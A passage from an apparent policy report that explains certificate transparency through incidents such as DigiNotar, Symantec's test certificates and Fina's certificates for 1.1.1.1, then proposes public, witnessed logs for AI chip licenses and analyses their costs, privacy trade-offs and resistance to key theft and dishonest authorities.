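Daily licenses with seven spares look best in theory, but the firmware design would need 1,825 fuse bits for them, far more than Petrie expects current chips to have free. Weekly licenses with one spare are probably the most practical choice for those chips, if they have a few hundred free bits. That would have covered outages as long as O2's and Firefox's, but not the 11 days it took to repair the last Chromecasts. The 2025 design has no such memory limit in its main blocks. With daily licenses and an eight-day cap, it would need about 11,600 signatures a second for a million chips, half of what Petrie's figures imply. Couriers could deliver licenses in any outage longer than a week.

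## What did certificate transparency change?

A short lifetime limits how long a wrongly signed certificate works, but nobody can revoke or investigate a certificate they don't know about. In 2011 only the CA had a full record of what it had signed, and DigiNotar had lost part of its record. Engineers at Google responded with certificate transparency (CT), a system of public logs that anyone can read and add to, but where nobody can remove an entry without being detected.

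CT's designers had considered other remedies. *Certificate Transparency*, a 2014 magazine article by Laurie, one of the designers, describes several. Chrome's built-in record of Google's own keys had exposed the DigiNotar certificate, but if every site had such a record, a site that lost its key would be unreachable until the record expired. A service that told browsers which certificates other people had seen for a site would raise a false alarm whenever the site renewed its certificate. CT lets CAs issue certificates much as before and makes those certificates public.

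### From the CA to the browser

A log is a server that a CA, a browser maker or another company runs. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, the original specification, describe how a certificate gets into one:

1. The CA signs a precertificate, which contains the same information as the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. It sends this to several logs.
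2. Each log checks that the signatures lead back to a root on its list. This keeps out spam, but the log does not check whether the domain's owner asked for the certificate.
3. The log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time.
4. The CA copies the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the customer.
5. The browser checks the timestamps using the logs' public keys. If there are too few valid ones, it refuses to connect.

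The precertificate is necessary because the timestamps go inside the certificate that the log is supposed to record. Signing a bad precertificate counts as issuing a bad certificate, even if the CA never issues the final certificate.

Programs called monitors download every new log entry and look for particular domains. If the owner of bank.example gets an alert about a certificate the bank didn't order, the owner can ask the CA to revoke it and can also tell the browser makers.

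Laurie's team first wanted each certificate to contain proof that it was already in the log. The CA would then have had to wait for all copies of the log to agree on the order of new entries, which could take hours or even days during an outage. CAs would not accept that delay, so they get a signed promise that the log will add the certificate, which a log can produce in under a millisecond. When *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* appeared in 2018, every log that Chrome trusted had 24 hours to add the certificate. An attacker who used a bad certificate immediately could have up to a day before the entry appeared, plus however long the domain's owner took to notice it. By comparison, the intruder's Google certificate from DigiNotar was in use for 24 days before anyone raised the alarm.

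### Proving what a log contains

A promise is worth little unless outsiders can check that the log adds its entries and never deletes them. Most of them can't download a whole log, so logs use a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses any number of entries into one 32-byte hash. With eight entries, the log computes:

- h1 = hash(entry 1), and h2 to h8 in the same way
- h12 = hash(h1 ‖ h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78
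- h1234 = hash(h12 ‖ h34) and h5678 = hash(h56 ‖ h78)
- root = hash(h1234 ‖ h5678)

Changing any entry would change the root. The log signs the root together with the number of entries to produce a signed tree head. Real logs also put one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Suppose a checker has the sixth certificate and wants proof that the log contains it. The log sends an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The checker hashes the certificate to get h6, combines h5 with h6 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the signed root, the certificate is in the tree. To fake a proof, the log would have to find false hashes that lead to the same root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

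A consistency proof shows that the log's operator has only added entries to the end. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today. Yesterday's root was hash(h1234 ‖ h56). The log sends h1234, h56 and h78. The checker rebuilds yesterday's root from the first two and today's root, hash(h1234 ‖ hash(h56 ‖ h78)), from all three. If both match the signed roots, today's log begins with the same six entries. If the operator had removed entry 3 overnight, no value of h1234 would work for both days.

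Doubling the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. The proof takes 20 hashes for a log with a million entries and 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, for a log with a billion. A consistency proof takes at most one more hash than an inclusion proof.

### When browsers began to require it

Google launched the first log in March 2013, filled with certificates its web crawler had found. Browsers could not reject unlogged certificates until nearly every site had a logged one, so enforcement took years. Most of the early dates come from *Our Story*, Certificate Transparency's own history. The two Firefox dates come from Keeler's *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (2025) and Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026).

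| Starting | Who | What needs a log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2015 | Chrome | Extended validation certificates, for which the CA also checks the company's identity |
| 1 June 2016 | Chrome | Every new certificate from Symantec |
| After 30 April 2018 | Chrome | Every new website certificate |
| After 15 October 2018 | Apple | Every new website certificate |
| February 2025 | Firefox on desktop computers | Website certificates from CAs in Mozilla's program |
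| Late 2025 | Firefox for Android | The same |
| 15 June 2026 | CAs that Chrome trusts | Every website precertificate, before the CA issues the certificate |

The last row is a different kind of rule because it applies to the CA. Until June 2026, a CA was allowed to issue an unlogged certificate, though browsers would reject it. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires CAs to log each certificate before issuing it. This should help software that never checks for timestamps if the CA complies, but a thief with a CA's key could still issue unlogged certificates.

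### Symantec's test certificates

Less than nine months after the rule for extended validation certificates took effect, it exposed a misissuance by a large CA. On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) reported in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google found it in the logs, including one run by DigiCert, a rival CA. Symantec had created the precertificate during an internal test. It was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think any users were at risk.

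Symantec then investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates covering five organizations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google's staff found several more certificates in the logs with "a few minutes of work". After a second audit, Symantec announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains.

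According to Mozilla, the practice began in 2009, more than six years before a log exposed it. Symantec had full access to its own records, yet its list was less complete than what outsiders could find in minutes. The logs were also incomplete, because Chrome did not yet require entries for ordinary certificates. Sleevi thought that logging those too might have revealed the problem sooner, so Google required Symantec to log them from June 2016.

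Logs later provided independent timestamps that helped prove WoSign had back-dated certificates. They also helped Facebook discover in 2016 that somebody had broken its internal policy on certificates. Domain owners can therefore use logs to catch mistakes by their own colleagues as well as by CAs.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a free DNS service at the address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up domain names. Devices that encrypt their lookups check a certificate for the numerical address, because they can't look up a name before they reach the service. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025.

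Fina explained that staff had been testing its live issuing system and had entered the wrong IP addresses. The certificates look like tests, since they name a fictional company, TEST D.D., and domains such as test11.hr. Most of the domains were unregistered, so Fina must have signed the certificates without checking who controlled the names. The address 1.1.1.1 is easy to type and notorious for turning up in test setups, according to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*.

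Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within 33 minutes of issuing them, and twice issued a replacement less than ten minutes later, which fits the story of a tester correcting mistakes. But it took 19 to 42 days to revoke another four, and revoked the last three only after Cloudflare complained. One of those three had been valid for 102 days. In total, there were about 144 days when at least one of the twelve was unrevoked.

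To impersonate the service, an attacker would have needed one of the private keys, a victim whose software trusted Fina, and control of the victim's connection. Fina said the keys never left its controlled environment and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare couldn't verify either claim. Microsoft's products trusted Fina's root by default, but Apple's, Google's and Mozilla's did not. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had diverted its traffic by announcing false routes, but an attacker on the path between a user and Cloudflare would have left no trace that Cloudflare could see. About 60% of the lookups sent to 1.1.1.1 are unencrypted, and an attacker could tamper with those without any certificate.

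The certificates were in the public logs, yet it was more than 18 months from the first one until somebody pointed them out on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare runs both a log and a service that alerts its customers to unexpected certificates. It missed its own for three reasons:

- The alert system did not cover certificates for IP addresses.
- It did not filter out enough of the legitimate certificates, and Cloudflare has too many for staff to review by hand.
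- Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare had not switched them on for all its domains.

After the certificates became public knowledge, two people reported them through Cloudflare's program for security reports, but staff misjudged both reports. The company started investigating on 3 September, 34 minutes after a post on the CT mailing list, *Incident Report*, gave the certificates' serial numbers. Microsoft had begun blocking the certificates by that evening, and Fina revoked the remaining three the next morning.

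An owner can filter better by comparing the logs with a list of the certificates it ordered and checking only those not on the list. For a company of Cloudflare's size, keeping that list complete is probably most of the work. A small company with two certificates can read every alert, if it has signed up for them.

### Software that doesn't check

Most DNS software doesn't require certificates to be logged, so Fina's certificates would have worked on a device that trusted Fina even if they hadn't been logged. Cloudflare therefore called the detection "a lucky one". Fina had logged its test certificates voluntarily, but a dishonest CA or an intruder would not have.

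Laurie had argued that when some clients require certificates to be logged, the rest gain a kind of herd immunity. The other clients do benefit when an attacker also wants to use the certificate against browsers, which require it to be logged. But an attacker can avoid the logs by choosing a target that doesn't check for log entries, such as DNS software or the download tool curl, which eMudhra's weak keys left exposed.

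Checking for certificate transparency has caused trouble for some software. According to *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*, a January 2026 discussion, some third-party applications used Chrome's lists of approved logs and would have stopped accepting certificates once every log on those lists had closed. Google planned to add two stand-in logs to the lists to keep the applications working.

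### Two versions of the same log

A log operator who wanted to help an attacker could keep two trees, showing the victim's browser one that contained the forged certificate for bank.example and showing the bank one that left it out. Every inclusion and consistency proof would pass, because each tree would be internally consistent.

A log that showed different versions of itself to different people would be caught only if those people compared what they had seen. Two signed tree heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the log misbehaved, since only the log's key can sign them. Laurie and colleagues wanted everyone who used a log to "gossip", or exchange tree heads. Laurie suggested that browsers and websites could swap a few each time they connected.

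Browsers do less than that. Keeler, an engineer at Mozilla, explained that Firefox treats the timestamps as extra signatures on the certificate and does not check the Merkle tree. A Firefox user therefore relies on attackers being unable to corrupt a CA and at least two logs together. That is much harder than corrupting one CA, but the protection is weaker than checking the Merkle tree would provide.

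When a browser checks the promises by asking a log about a certificate, it reveals which site the user is visiting. Online revocation checks had the same privacy problem. Laurie and colleagues suggested asking for certificates in batches or going through a trusted third party. Chrome long relied on a simpler protection, requiring a timestamp from at least one log that Google ran. It began auditing timestamps in March 2021 and dropped the Google requirement in April 2022, according to Hardenize, a security monitoring company.

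The best-known split happened by accident when Izenpe, a Spanish CA that ran a log, also used the log's real signing key in a test system. The two systems signed different trees with the same key, and people monitoring the log noticed in May 2016. Browser makers stopped accepting Izenpe as a log operator.

### Logs that broke

Logs also fail without any dishonesty. On 30 June 2021, Andrew Ayer's monitor raised an alert about a log called Yeti 2022 because the root the monitor calculated from the first 65,569,149 entries didn't match the one the log had signed. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) describes tracing the fault to entry 65,562,066 and flipping each of the 256 bits of that entry's hash in turn until the result fitted the tree. A single bit had changed, probably because of faulty hardware or a cosmic ray.

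The operator could not repair the log. Changing the entry to match the wrong hash would have required finding a certificate with that hash, which is practically impossible. Signing a corrected root for the same number of entries would have created a second version of the log. So the operator stopped adding entries, and browsers stopped relying on the log. Seven other logs had failed before then.

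None of those failures affected web users, because browser makers had planned for them. In 2021, Chrome and Apple required each certificate to have between two and five timestamps, depending on its lifetime. Each timestamp had to come from a log that they approved at the time of signing, and at least one of those logs still had to be approved when a user visited the site. If one log failed, the others kept the certificate working. These rules also covered a log whose private key was compromised in 2020. Forged timestamps from that log could still count towards the total, but they could not meet the requirement for a timestamp from a log that was still approved.

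In November 2015, two of Google's certificate transparency logs accepted three certificates with invalid signatures. Hurst (2016), in *November 2015 Google ‘pilot’ and ‘aviator’ logged 3 certs with invalid signatures*, attributed this to a bug that made the signature check fail open for some certificates. The error did little harm because browsers would have rejected the certificates anyway.

### What publication reveals

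Logging a certificate publishes the domain names in it. A certificate for new-product.bank.example reveals the product to the public, and one for vpn.bank.example shows attackers where they might try to break in. Cloudflare (2025), announcing its log-search tool, says that researchers use the data to study the internet, security teams use it to look for phishing sites, and testers use it to map all the systems that a target has exposed. Criminals can presumably use it to map targets too.

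Some DigiCert customers used to ask the company to keep their certificates out of the logs for branding, privacy or security reasons. DigiCert stopped allowing this on 1 June 2026 because of Chrome's new policy (DigiCert, 2026). A customer who wants secrecy can use a private CA, whose certificates need no log entry, but then has to install that CA's root on every device that will connect, because devices don't trust it by default.

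### Cheaper logs

Logs have also become expensive to run. The original design requires a log to answer individual queries about its tree, usually from a large database. In the newer static design, the log publishes its tree as ordinary files that anyone can copy and cache. New entries also appear sooner. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* requires these logs to add entries within one minute, whereas the normal limit in 2018 was 24 hours.

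Let's Encrypt stopped adding entries to its old-style logs on 30 November 2025 and planned to shut them down on 28 February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). For a while, Chrome still required one timestamp from an old-style log, in case the software for the newer static logs failed or monitors could not yet read their format. By November 2025, three operators had approved static logs, and Chrome's CT team proposed dropping that rule (DeBlasio, 2025, *Discussion*). CAs could have relied on the change from mid-March 2026 at the earliest.

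MerkleMap, a company that makes logs searchable, refused to support the new static log design. Its *Static Certificate Transparency* disputes the cost argument for the design. Let's Encrypt had put its costs at close to $1 million a year, but its logs grow by at most 20 terabytes a year, and storing that much on Amazon's database service costs about $27,600. MerkleMap accepts that storage is only part of the cost, but thought the whole database should cost no more than $200,000 a year. The dispute matters beyond Let's Encrypt because monitors have to support every design in use, and any monitor that can't read static logs will miss certificates that appear only in them.

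### Merkle tree certificates

The next change is larger and comes from the threat of quantum computers, because signatures that resist them are much longer than today's. Opening a typical secure page involves two public keys and five signatures: one from the website, one on each of two certificates, and two from logs. With ECDSA, these total about 450 bytes per new connection. With ML-DSA-44, a standard quantum-resistant scheme with 2,420-byte signatures and 1,312-byte public keys, they would total about 14,700 bytes.

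Merkle tree certificates avoid most of that by combining the certificate with the log. The CA puts a large batch of certificates in one tree and signs only the tree head. The website then sends its public key and an inclusion proof. If the browser already has the tree head, it needs no signature from the CA or from a log. For a batch of a million certificates, the proof is 640 bytes, and the total with the website's own key and signature is about 4,400 bytes. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), an IETF draft standard, explains that a longer version with signatures is needed if the browser hasn't received the tree head or the site's certificate is too new to be included in it.

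This would also close the gap between a log's promise and the entry itself, because a certificate would not exist until it was in a tree. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) calls it "impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree", which is a little too strong because a dishonest CA could sign a second tree head and show it only to its victims. Somebody else therefore has to see the same tree. Google's plan includes "mirroring cosigners", outside organizations that would copy the CA's tree and sign it as well. Google also hopes that continuous public monitoring can replace annual audits, which missed the problems at TürkTrust, WoSign and eMudhra.

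Chrome and Cloudflare are already testing these certificates on real traffic, with an ordinary certificate as a fallback for each one. Google intends to invite experienced log operators to help start the public system in the first quarter of 2027, and to open it to other CAs in the third quarter. It has no immediate plan to accept conventional certificates with quantum-resistant signatures from public CAs. Once the system opens to other CAs, websites would be able to refuse the older kind of certificate.

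## What would a public log of chip licenses catch?

Unlike a forged certificate, a forged chip license never reaches a victim who might expose it. A public log could make forged licenses visible if chips rejected any license missing from it.

Nobody seems to have published a full design for such a log, though several proposals come close. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a global registry of each chip's owner, location and declared use, which would record chips but not licenses. Petrie suggests that security blocks could jointly write a tamper-resistant record of the work they had allowed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes an option in which a chip would send out certificates describing its work and lose functions if it got no confirmation that they had been received. Ansari's twenty mechanisms include chip registries but no log of licenses.

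The closest match to a public log of chip licenses is a proposal in *d/acc* (2025), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if they received three signatures a week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. A chip could also require proof that the bodies had published the signatures on a blockchain. This would be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Buterin's aim is a worldwide slowdown. The scheme couldn't enforce export controls, because the same signatures would work on every chip, including smuggled ones. The design of a log for licenses that name individual chips has to be inferred from the web's logs and Petrie's chips.

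### What an entry would contain

*Resourced Authority* puts four things in a license: the AI model, a compute budget, a time window and a policy. Publishing the model and the policy would reveal a company's plans, so a log entry should hold less. About 180 bytes would be enough for:

- a chip code, which only people with access to the chip can recognize
- an owner code, which the company that ordered the license can recognize
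- a hash of the request
- the amount of work and the time of issue
- the authority's signature

The chip would compute its code as hash(secret ‖ n), where the secret is a number stored in the chip's fuses and n is the license number. The code would change with every license, so outsiders couldn't follow one chip through the log. The owner code would work the same way, using the order number and a secret that the owner shares with the authority.

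A license would then reach a chip in five steps:

1. The owner sends the request to a log operator, who records it and returns a signed receipt.
2. The authority reads the request and signs either a license or a refusal.
3. The log operator adds the answer to the log and signs the new tree head.
4. The owner loads the license into the chip, along with the tree head and an inclusion proof.
5. The chip checks the authority's signature, the log's signature, the proof and its own chip code.

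Requests and refusals can go into a separate log, since the chip never has to check them.

### Who would read it

Domain owners monitor certificate logs to protect their customers, but a smuggler has no reason to report a forged chip license. Other people would therefore have to do most of the useful monitoring of a license log, and they would need information to compare it with.

| Reader | What the reader can compare with the log | What would look wrong |
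|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Its own orders | A license under its owner code that it never ordered, or a request with no answer |
| Licensing authority | Its approvals and its register of chips | A license it never approved, or many chips that stop renewing together |
| Treaty partner | Chip production, sales records and inspections | A license for a chip that nobody can produce |

Owners would still catch some abuse. If an attacker took over a company's account and ordered licenses for smuggled chips, as the Comodo attacker ordered certificates, the company would find owner codes in the log for orders it had not placed.

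*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that if chips had to report their locations, it would alert the authorities if a large number stopped reporting. A sudden drop in license renewals would be a similar warning, although a data center closing for repairs would look the same at first.

### Four kinds of abuse

Suppose a thief copies the authority's signing key and signs licenses for 10,000 smuggled chips. The authority might never learn of these licenses without a log. A log would force the thief to either submit the licenses to it or steal the log's key as well. If the thief submitted them, the first time the authority compared the log with its own records, it would find 10,000 licenses it had never approved.

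The log operator could also stop accepting licenses signed with a stolen key, a remedy that Petrie's 2025 design lacks. The operator would need some other way to recognize the authority's genuine licenses, such as a second signature that the chips don't check. The operator should also reject any license for an unusually large amount of work, because otherwise a thief could log licenses for years of computing in the hour before anyone noticed.

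A corrupt insider is harder to catch, because an insider can approve the licenses in the authority's own records, which will then match the log. The insider might book the licenses to a real customer, who could notice the extra orders, or to an invented one, which probably only an outside audit would expose. The log would help mainly after someone became suspicious, because the insider could not delete entries that other people had already copied, whereas the intruder at DigiNotar controlled the servers that held the records.

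The authority itself might secretly license a favored party. *d/acc* expects governments to exempt their own militaries from AI safety rules by default, so treaty partners would probably worry about this case most. The total number of licenses in the log would not be enough to reveal it. Suppose a country has a million registered chips that are busy 80% of the time and use daily licenses. The log would show about 800,000 licenses a day. Another 10,000 chips running secretly would raise that to 810,000, still well below the million that the registered chips could use.

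*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a related check called compute accounting, in which a country must disclose enough certificates to explain all the work its chips could have done. This check is also tight only when the chips run almost constantly.

Sampling the log's entries works better than checking totals. Inspectors could pick 300 of the day's 810,000 entries at random and ask to see each chip, which would have to reproduce its chip code in front of them. They would have about a 98% chance of picking at least one of the secret chips. The government could refuse to show a chip at a military site, but the inspectors would know which entries it had refused to explain. If a government had its chipmaker build chips with no license check, or with a different public key, those chips would not appear in the log.

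This check fits the firmware design better than the 2025 design, whose random nonces don't show which chip sent them. Under the 2025 design, a dishonest authority could log a secret chip's nonces under the code of an idle registered chip. Inspectors who asked to see the registered chip would find it and miss the secret one. To prevent this, chips would have to sign their nonces, and the log would have to record the signatures for inspectors to check.

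Unfair refusals would leave no trace in a log of licenses. If a chip has no new entry, it might have lost its license, or its owner might have scrapped it. The owner should therefore send each request to the log operator first. The operator's receipt would prove when the owner asked, and the authority would then have to publish a license or a refusal within a set time. Laurie and colleagues proposed logs for certificate revocation for a similar reason, since a certificate authority can be dishonest about which certificates it withdraws.

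With the request log, an owner who thought the authority was stalling could reveal its owner codes to a court and show, for example, that it had waited nine days while others waited one. If entries named the applicant's country, treaty partners could compare waiting times between countries, but the log wouldn't let them check whether a stated reason for refusal was true. To keep out spam, the log operator would have to limit requests to registered chips, so an authority could quietly shut out an owner by refusing to register its chips.

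### A chip that sees only what its owner shows it

If a log shows different versions to different people, they can detect this by comparing signed tree heads. A chip inside an adversary's building can't make that comparison, because every message it receives passes through the adversary.

An adversary who has stolen both the license key and the log key can sign their own licenses, build a private tree that contains only those licenses, and sign its root. The chip will accept the inclusion proofs because they are correct, but none of these licenses will appear in the public log. So for the chip, the log's signature is only a second signature that a license needs. The inclusion proof adds no protection beyond that signature, though it does let the operator sign once for a whole batch of licenses.

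The benefit therefore depends on keeping the two keys apart. If a thief has an independent 5% chance of getting each key in a given year, the chance of getting both is 0.25%. If both keys sit on the same servers, the thief can get both in one break-in, and the chance is again about 5%. A different organization should run the log, with its own staff and equipment.

This is close to quorum signing, but the log operator has an easier job than the other signers. It records the license and signs, which software can do in milliseconds, and doesn't judge whether the applicant deserves it. A university or a standards body might agree to run the log even if it would not agree to decide who gets AI chips. A thief who has the license key but not the log key also has to leave a public record, which joint signing alone would not produce.

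Software logs also use witnesses, independent parties that each keep the last tree head they signed and sign a new one only after checking that the operator has removed nothing. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* builds witnesses into a log of software signatures. If chips also required signatures from two of three witnesses, an adversary with the license key and the log key would still need two witness keys to use a private tree. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year and the thefts are independent, the chance of an adversary stealing enough keys in the same year is about one in 55,000.

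Witnesses could also wait before signing. Laurie and colleagues considered a log that would return proof that monitors had seen a certificate and had time to act, but this was far too slow for CAs. A chip with a week of spare licenses could wait a day. A thief's licenses would then be public for 24 hours before they worked, and the authority could ask the witnesses not to sign. The delay would be a serious problem under the 2025 design, where a chip that lost power would sit idle for that day.

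### What the checks cost

At one entry per chip per day, a million chips need a new million-entry tree each day. Proving that an entry is in the tree takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The entries come to about 180 MB a day, or 66 GB a year, which is roughly 1/300 of the maximum yearly growth of Let's Encrypt's logs. Anyone with a home internet connection could keep a complete copy.

Logging every security block's license separately would make the log much larger. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day would produce 2 billion entries a day. Each proof would need 31 hashes, or 992 bytes, and the log would grow by 360 GB a day. A single tree that took one entry per chip per day would also reach about 1.8 billion entries after five years and need 31 hashes per proof, which is a reason to start a new tree each day.

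A chip might have to wait most of a day for a daily tree. Hourly trees would cut the wait to an hour at most and, with about 42,000 entries each, would cut the proof to 16 hashes.

For a small security block, the extra circuitry matters more than the extra data. The block would use ten hashes to confirm that its nonce is in the chip's request, then 20 more to confirm that the license is in the log. The chip's ordinary circuits can compute the first ten because they hold all the nonces, so each chip needs less than a kilobyte from outside, compared with 64 KB for separate signatures for 1,000 blocks.

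But each block has to repeat the hashing itself because it can't trust the circuits around it, and Petrie's description of the block includes no hash circuit. Compact circuits for SHA-256, a standard hash function, take very roughly 9,000 gates, about as many as the ECDSA circuit. Adding one would increase a block from 40,000 transistors to about 76,000, so ten thousand blocks would use just under 1% of an H100's transistors instead of 0.5%. The ECDSA circuit can check the log's signature as well as the authority's, so checking the log's signature only requires the block to store a second public key.

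Blocks would not need the hash circuit if the log operator signed each block's license separately. Chips would have the same protection from thieves, but the operator would have to sign as often as the authority does.

A required log is another service that can fail. Sigstore aims for 99.5% availability on its public log, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. Chips with several days of allowance would keep running through an outage of that length unless they restarted during it. If there were three independent logs, each available 99.5% of the time, and chips needed signatures from any two, fewer than two logs would be available for about 39 minutes a year.

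### Keeping fleet sizes secret

A log that listed device IDs would let anyone count a company's chips and watch a new data center start up. O'Gara and colleagues warn that chip owners will worry about trade secrets and that governments could use hardware mechanisms for surveillance.

Hashing the device ID alone would not hide it. If the IDs were 40-bit serial numbers, a single graphics card could hash all trillion or so of them within minutes and match the results to the log. The codes also need a secret input, as in the chip and owner codes above.

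Even with good codes, the timing of entries would reveal a lot. If 10,000 entries arrived within a few minutes of a storm, readers could guess that a data center of about that size had lost power. The log's operator could make this harder to see by shuffling each hour's entries and leaving out the exact times, though a large restart might still stand out in the hourly count.

National totals are harder to conceal, because the number of log entries gives a fair estimate of how many chips are running. Publishing only a combined total for all countries would help hide them, but treaty partners want the national figures. Governments could let only treaty partners read the log, but this would exclude outside readers like the one who pointed out Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1.

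Companies already keep verifiable records of AI hardware without revealing how much they have. In 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced an append-only ledger of the Google Cloud hardware that Apple uses to run AI models, including systems with Nvidia chips. InfoQ (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the hardware's capacity or regions.

### Logs for software and firmware

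Software developers already use logs similar to the one chip licenses would need. The Go programming language's checksum database stores a hash of every published module, according to Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025). An attacker who releases a malicious version can't hide or later change its entry without outsiders noticing.

Users can search Rekor, Sigstore's log of software signatures, by public key. A developer can look there for signatures made with their key that they did not make, and a licensing authority would discover a stolen key the same way. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a project that logs its signatures in Rekor by default. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* reports that NVIDIA's software catalog began using Sigstore to sign AI models in July 2025, and that users can verify signed content offline, as a chip in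 an isolated data center would have to.

*Aegon* (2026) applies the same kind of hash tree to licenses, although these let AI systems use published content rather than authorize chips. Auditors can check that nobody altered a transaction after it was recorded.

Apple's system is the closest example to a chip that accepts only logged licenses. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, an iPhone sends a request only to servers whose attested software matches a release in a public log. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates are already available, so researchers can inspect it. Apple both approves the software and publishes the log, so the protection depends heavily on outsiders checking the log. For the most sensitive components on Google's hardware, Apple requires attestation that relies on two independent vendors, which is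 the same precaution as keeping a log key separate from a license key. However, the iPhone's owner wants these checks to work and has no reason to give the phone a false log.

A log of chip firmware might be more worthwhile than a log of licenses. In Petrie's firmware design, the chipmaker could sign a release that omits the license check. If chips ran only firmware recorded in a public log, the chipmaker could not secretly give such a release to a favored customer. Experts could examine every release, since there would be perhaps a few dozen a year, and the entries would not reveal who owns how many chips. The boot hardware would have to check the log's signature, which rules out most chips already sold.

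## Who would be trusted to grant and refuse licenses?

A public log can show that an issuer has misbehaved, but somebody still has to act on the evidence. On the web, the root programs at Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla do this. No law appointed them, but they can reject an issuer because they write the software that checks certificates. They have a reason to do so, since their own users suffer when a CA signs something false.

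### How root programs discipline CAs

A CA that sells website certificates needs all four programs to accept its root, because few customers would buy a certificate that fails in a major browser. Any one program can therefore end a CA's business by rejecting its root. A program that is too lenient mostly endangers its own users. Microsoft accepted Fina's root when the others did not, so the false certificates for 1.1.1.1 mainly threatened people who used Microsoft's products.

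Root programs have several penalties, some much harsher than others. Most would be hard to copy for a licensing authority.

| Penalty | CA that received it | Equivalent for a licensing authority |
|---|---|---|
| Block one intermediate but keep the root | Trustwave, 2012 | Chips would have to learn that a working key is no longer good, and their owners control what they learn |
| Accept new certificates only if they are in a public log | Symantec, 2016 | Works only if the chips already check a log |
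| Keep accepting old certificates but reject new ones | WoSign, 2016, and eMudhra, 2026 | Chips would need a date or a log timestamp they can trust |
| Remove the root | DigiNotar, 2011 | New firmware, or impossible if the key is in the circuit |

The milder penalties make root programs more willing to act. Removing DigiNotar's root forced its customers to replace their certificates in a hurry, whereas Chrome let eMudhra's customers keep theirs until they could switch to another authority.

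The arrangement has faults. Google runs a CA as well as a root program, so it judges its own competitors. Nobody elected the four companies, and all are American. But Mozilla argues its cases in public, where the accused CA and anyone else can reply, and users who dislike one browser maker's decisions can switch browsers.

### Were some CAs too big to remove?

In 2011, many security researchers thought the root programs could punish only small CAs. The Register (2011) reported that browser makers could not remove the largest CAs' roots without disrupting huge parts of the internet, and compared those CAs to the banks governments had rescued. After DigiNotar collapsed, Threatpost's *Are Some Certificate Authorities Too Big To Fail?* raised the same worry about Comodo and VeriSign. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said Comodo would have been far harder to remove than DigiNotar because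 it had about a quarter of the market. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Economic Failures of HTTPS Encryption*, quoted a paper that reached the same conclusion about all the major CAs.

Comodo did escape lightly, and Access Now's *Weakest Link in the Chain* used its case as evidence that a breach can have no negative consequences for a CA. But a root program could reasonably have treated Comodo and DigiNotar differently even if they had been the same size, because Comodo found its nine false certificates almost immediately and could list every one. DigiNotar could not list all of its own, and the researcher Moxie Marlinspike told Threatpost that "we may never track them all down".

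Later events also weakened the claim. Symantec, which had bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010, was one of the two companies that seemed too big to fail in 2011, but Chrome expelled it in 2018. Because of Symantec's size, Chrome spread the removal over more than a year. The removal was possible because Symantec's customers could get certificates elsewhere.

If a single authority issued all licenses, its customers would have no alternative. Removing it without a successor would stop every chip that depends on it, so even a government with clear proof of abuse might hesitate.

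### Removing an authority whose key is in the chip

In Petrie's firmware design, the chipmaker could act as a root program. It signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key, so it could replace a bad regulator's key with the key of a better one. The company would then be judging its own regulator. It would also have to obey its own government, so it probably could not remove its home regulator's key without permission.

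The 2025 design has no such judge, because nobody can change the public key in the circuit. A government could still dismiss the agency's leadership and move the signing devices to a new agency, which would use the same private key. This would help if the problem was bad decisions, but not if a dismissed official had kept a copy of the key. A government also cannot dismiss the staff of another country's agency.

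If several holders share the key, they can expel a member without modifying the chips. Suppose three regulators, A, B and C, hold shares of one key, any two can sign, and C is found to be selling its approval. A and B can run a protocol that creates new shares of the same private key for themselves and a replacement, D. The public key stays the same, so the chips need no update. C's old share doesn't work with the new ones, but A and B must also destroy their old shares, because C could combine its share with either of those to recover the key.

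How regulators can expel one of their own depends on the signing rule. Any group large enough to sign can expel the rest, so under a two-of-three rule, two corrupt regulators could expel the honest one. If all three must sign, the others cannot expel a regulator without its help.

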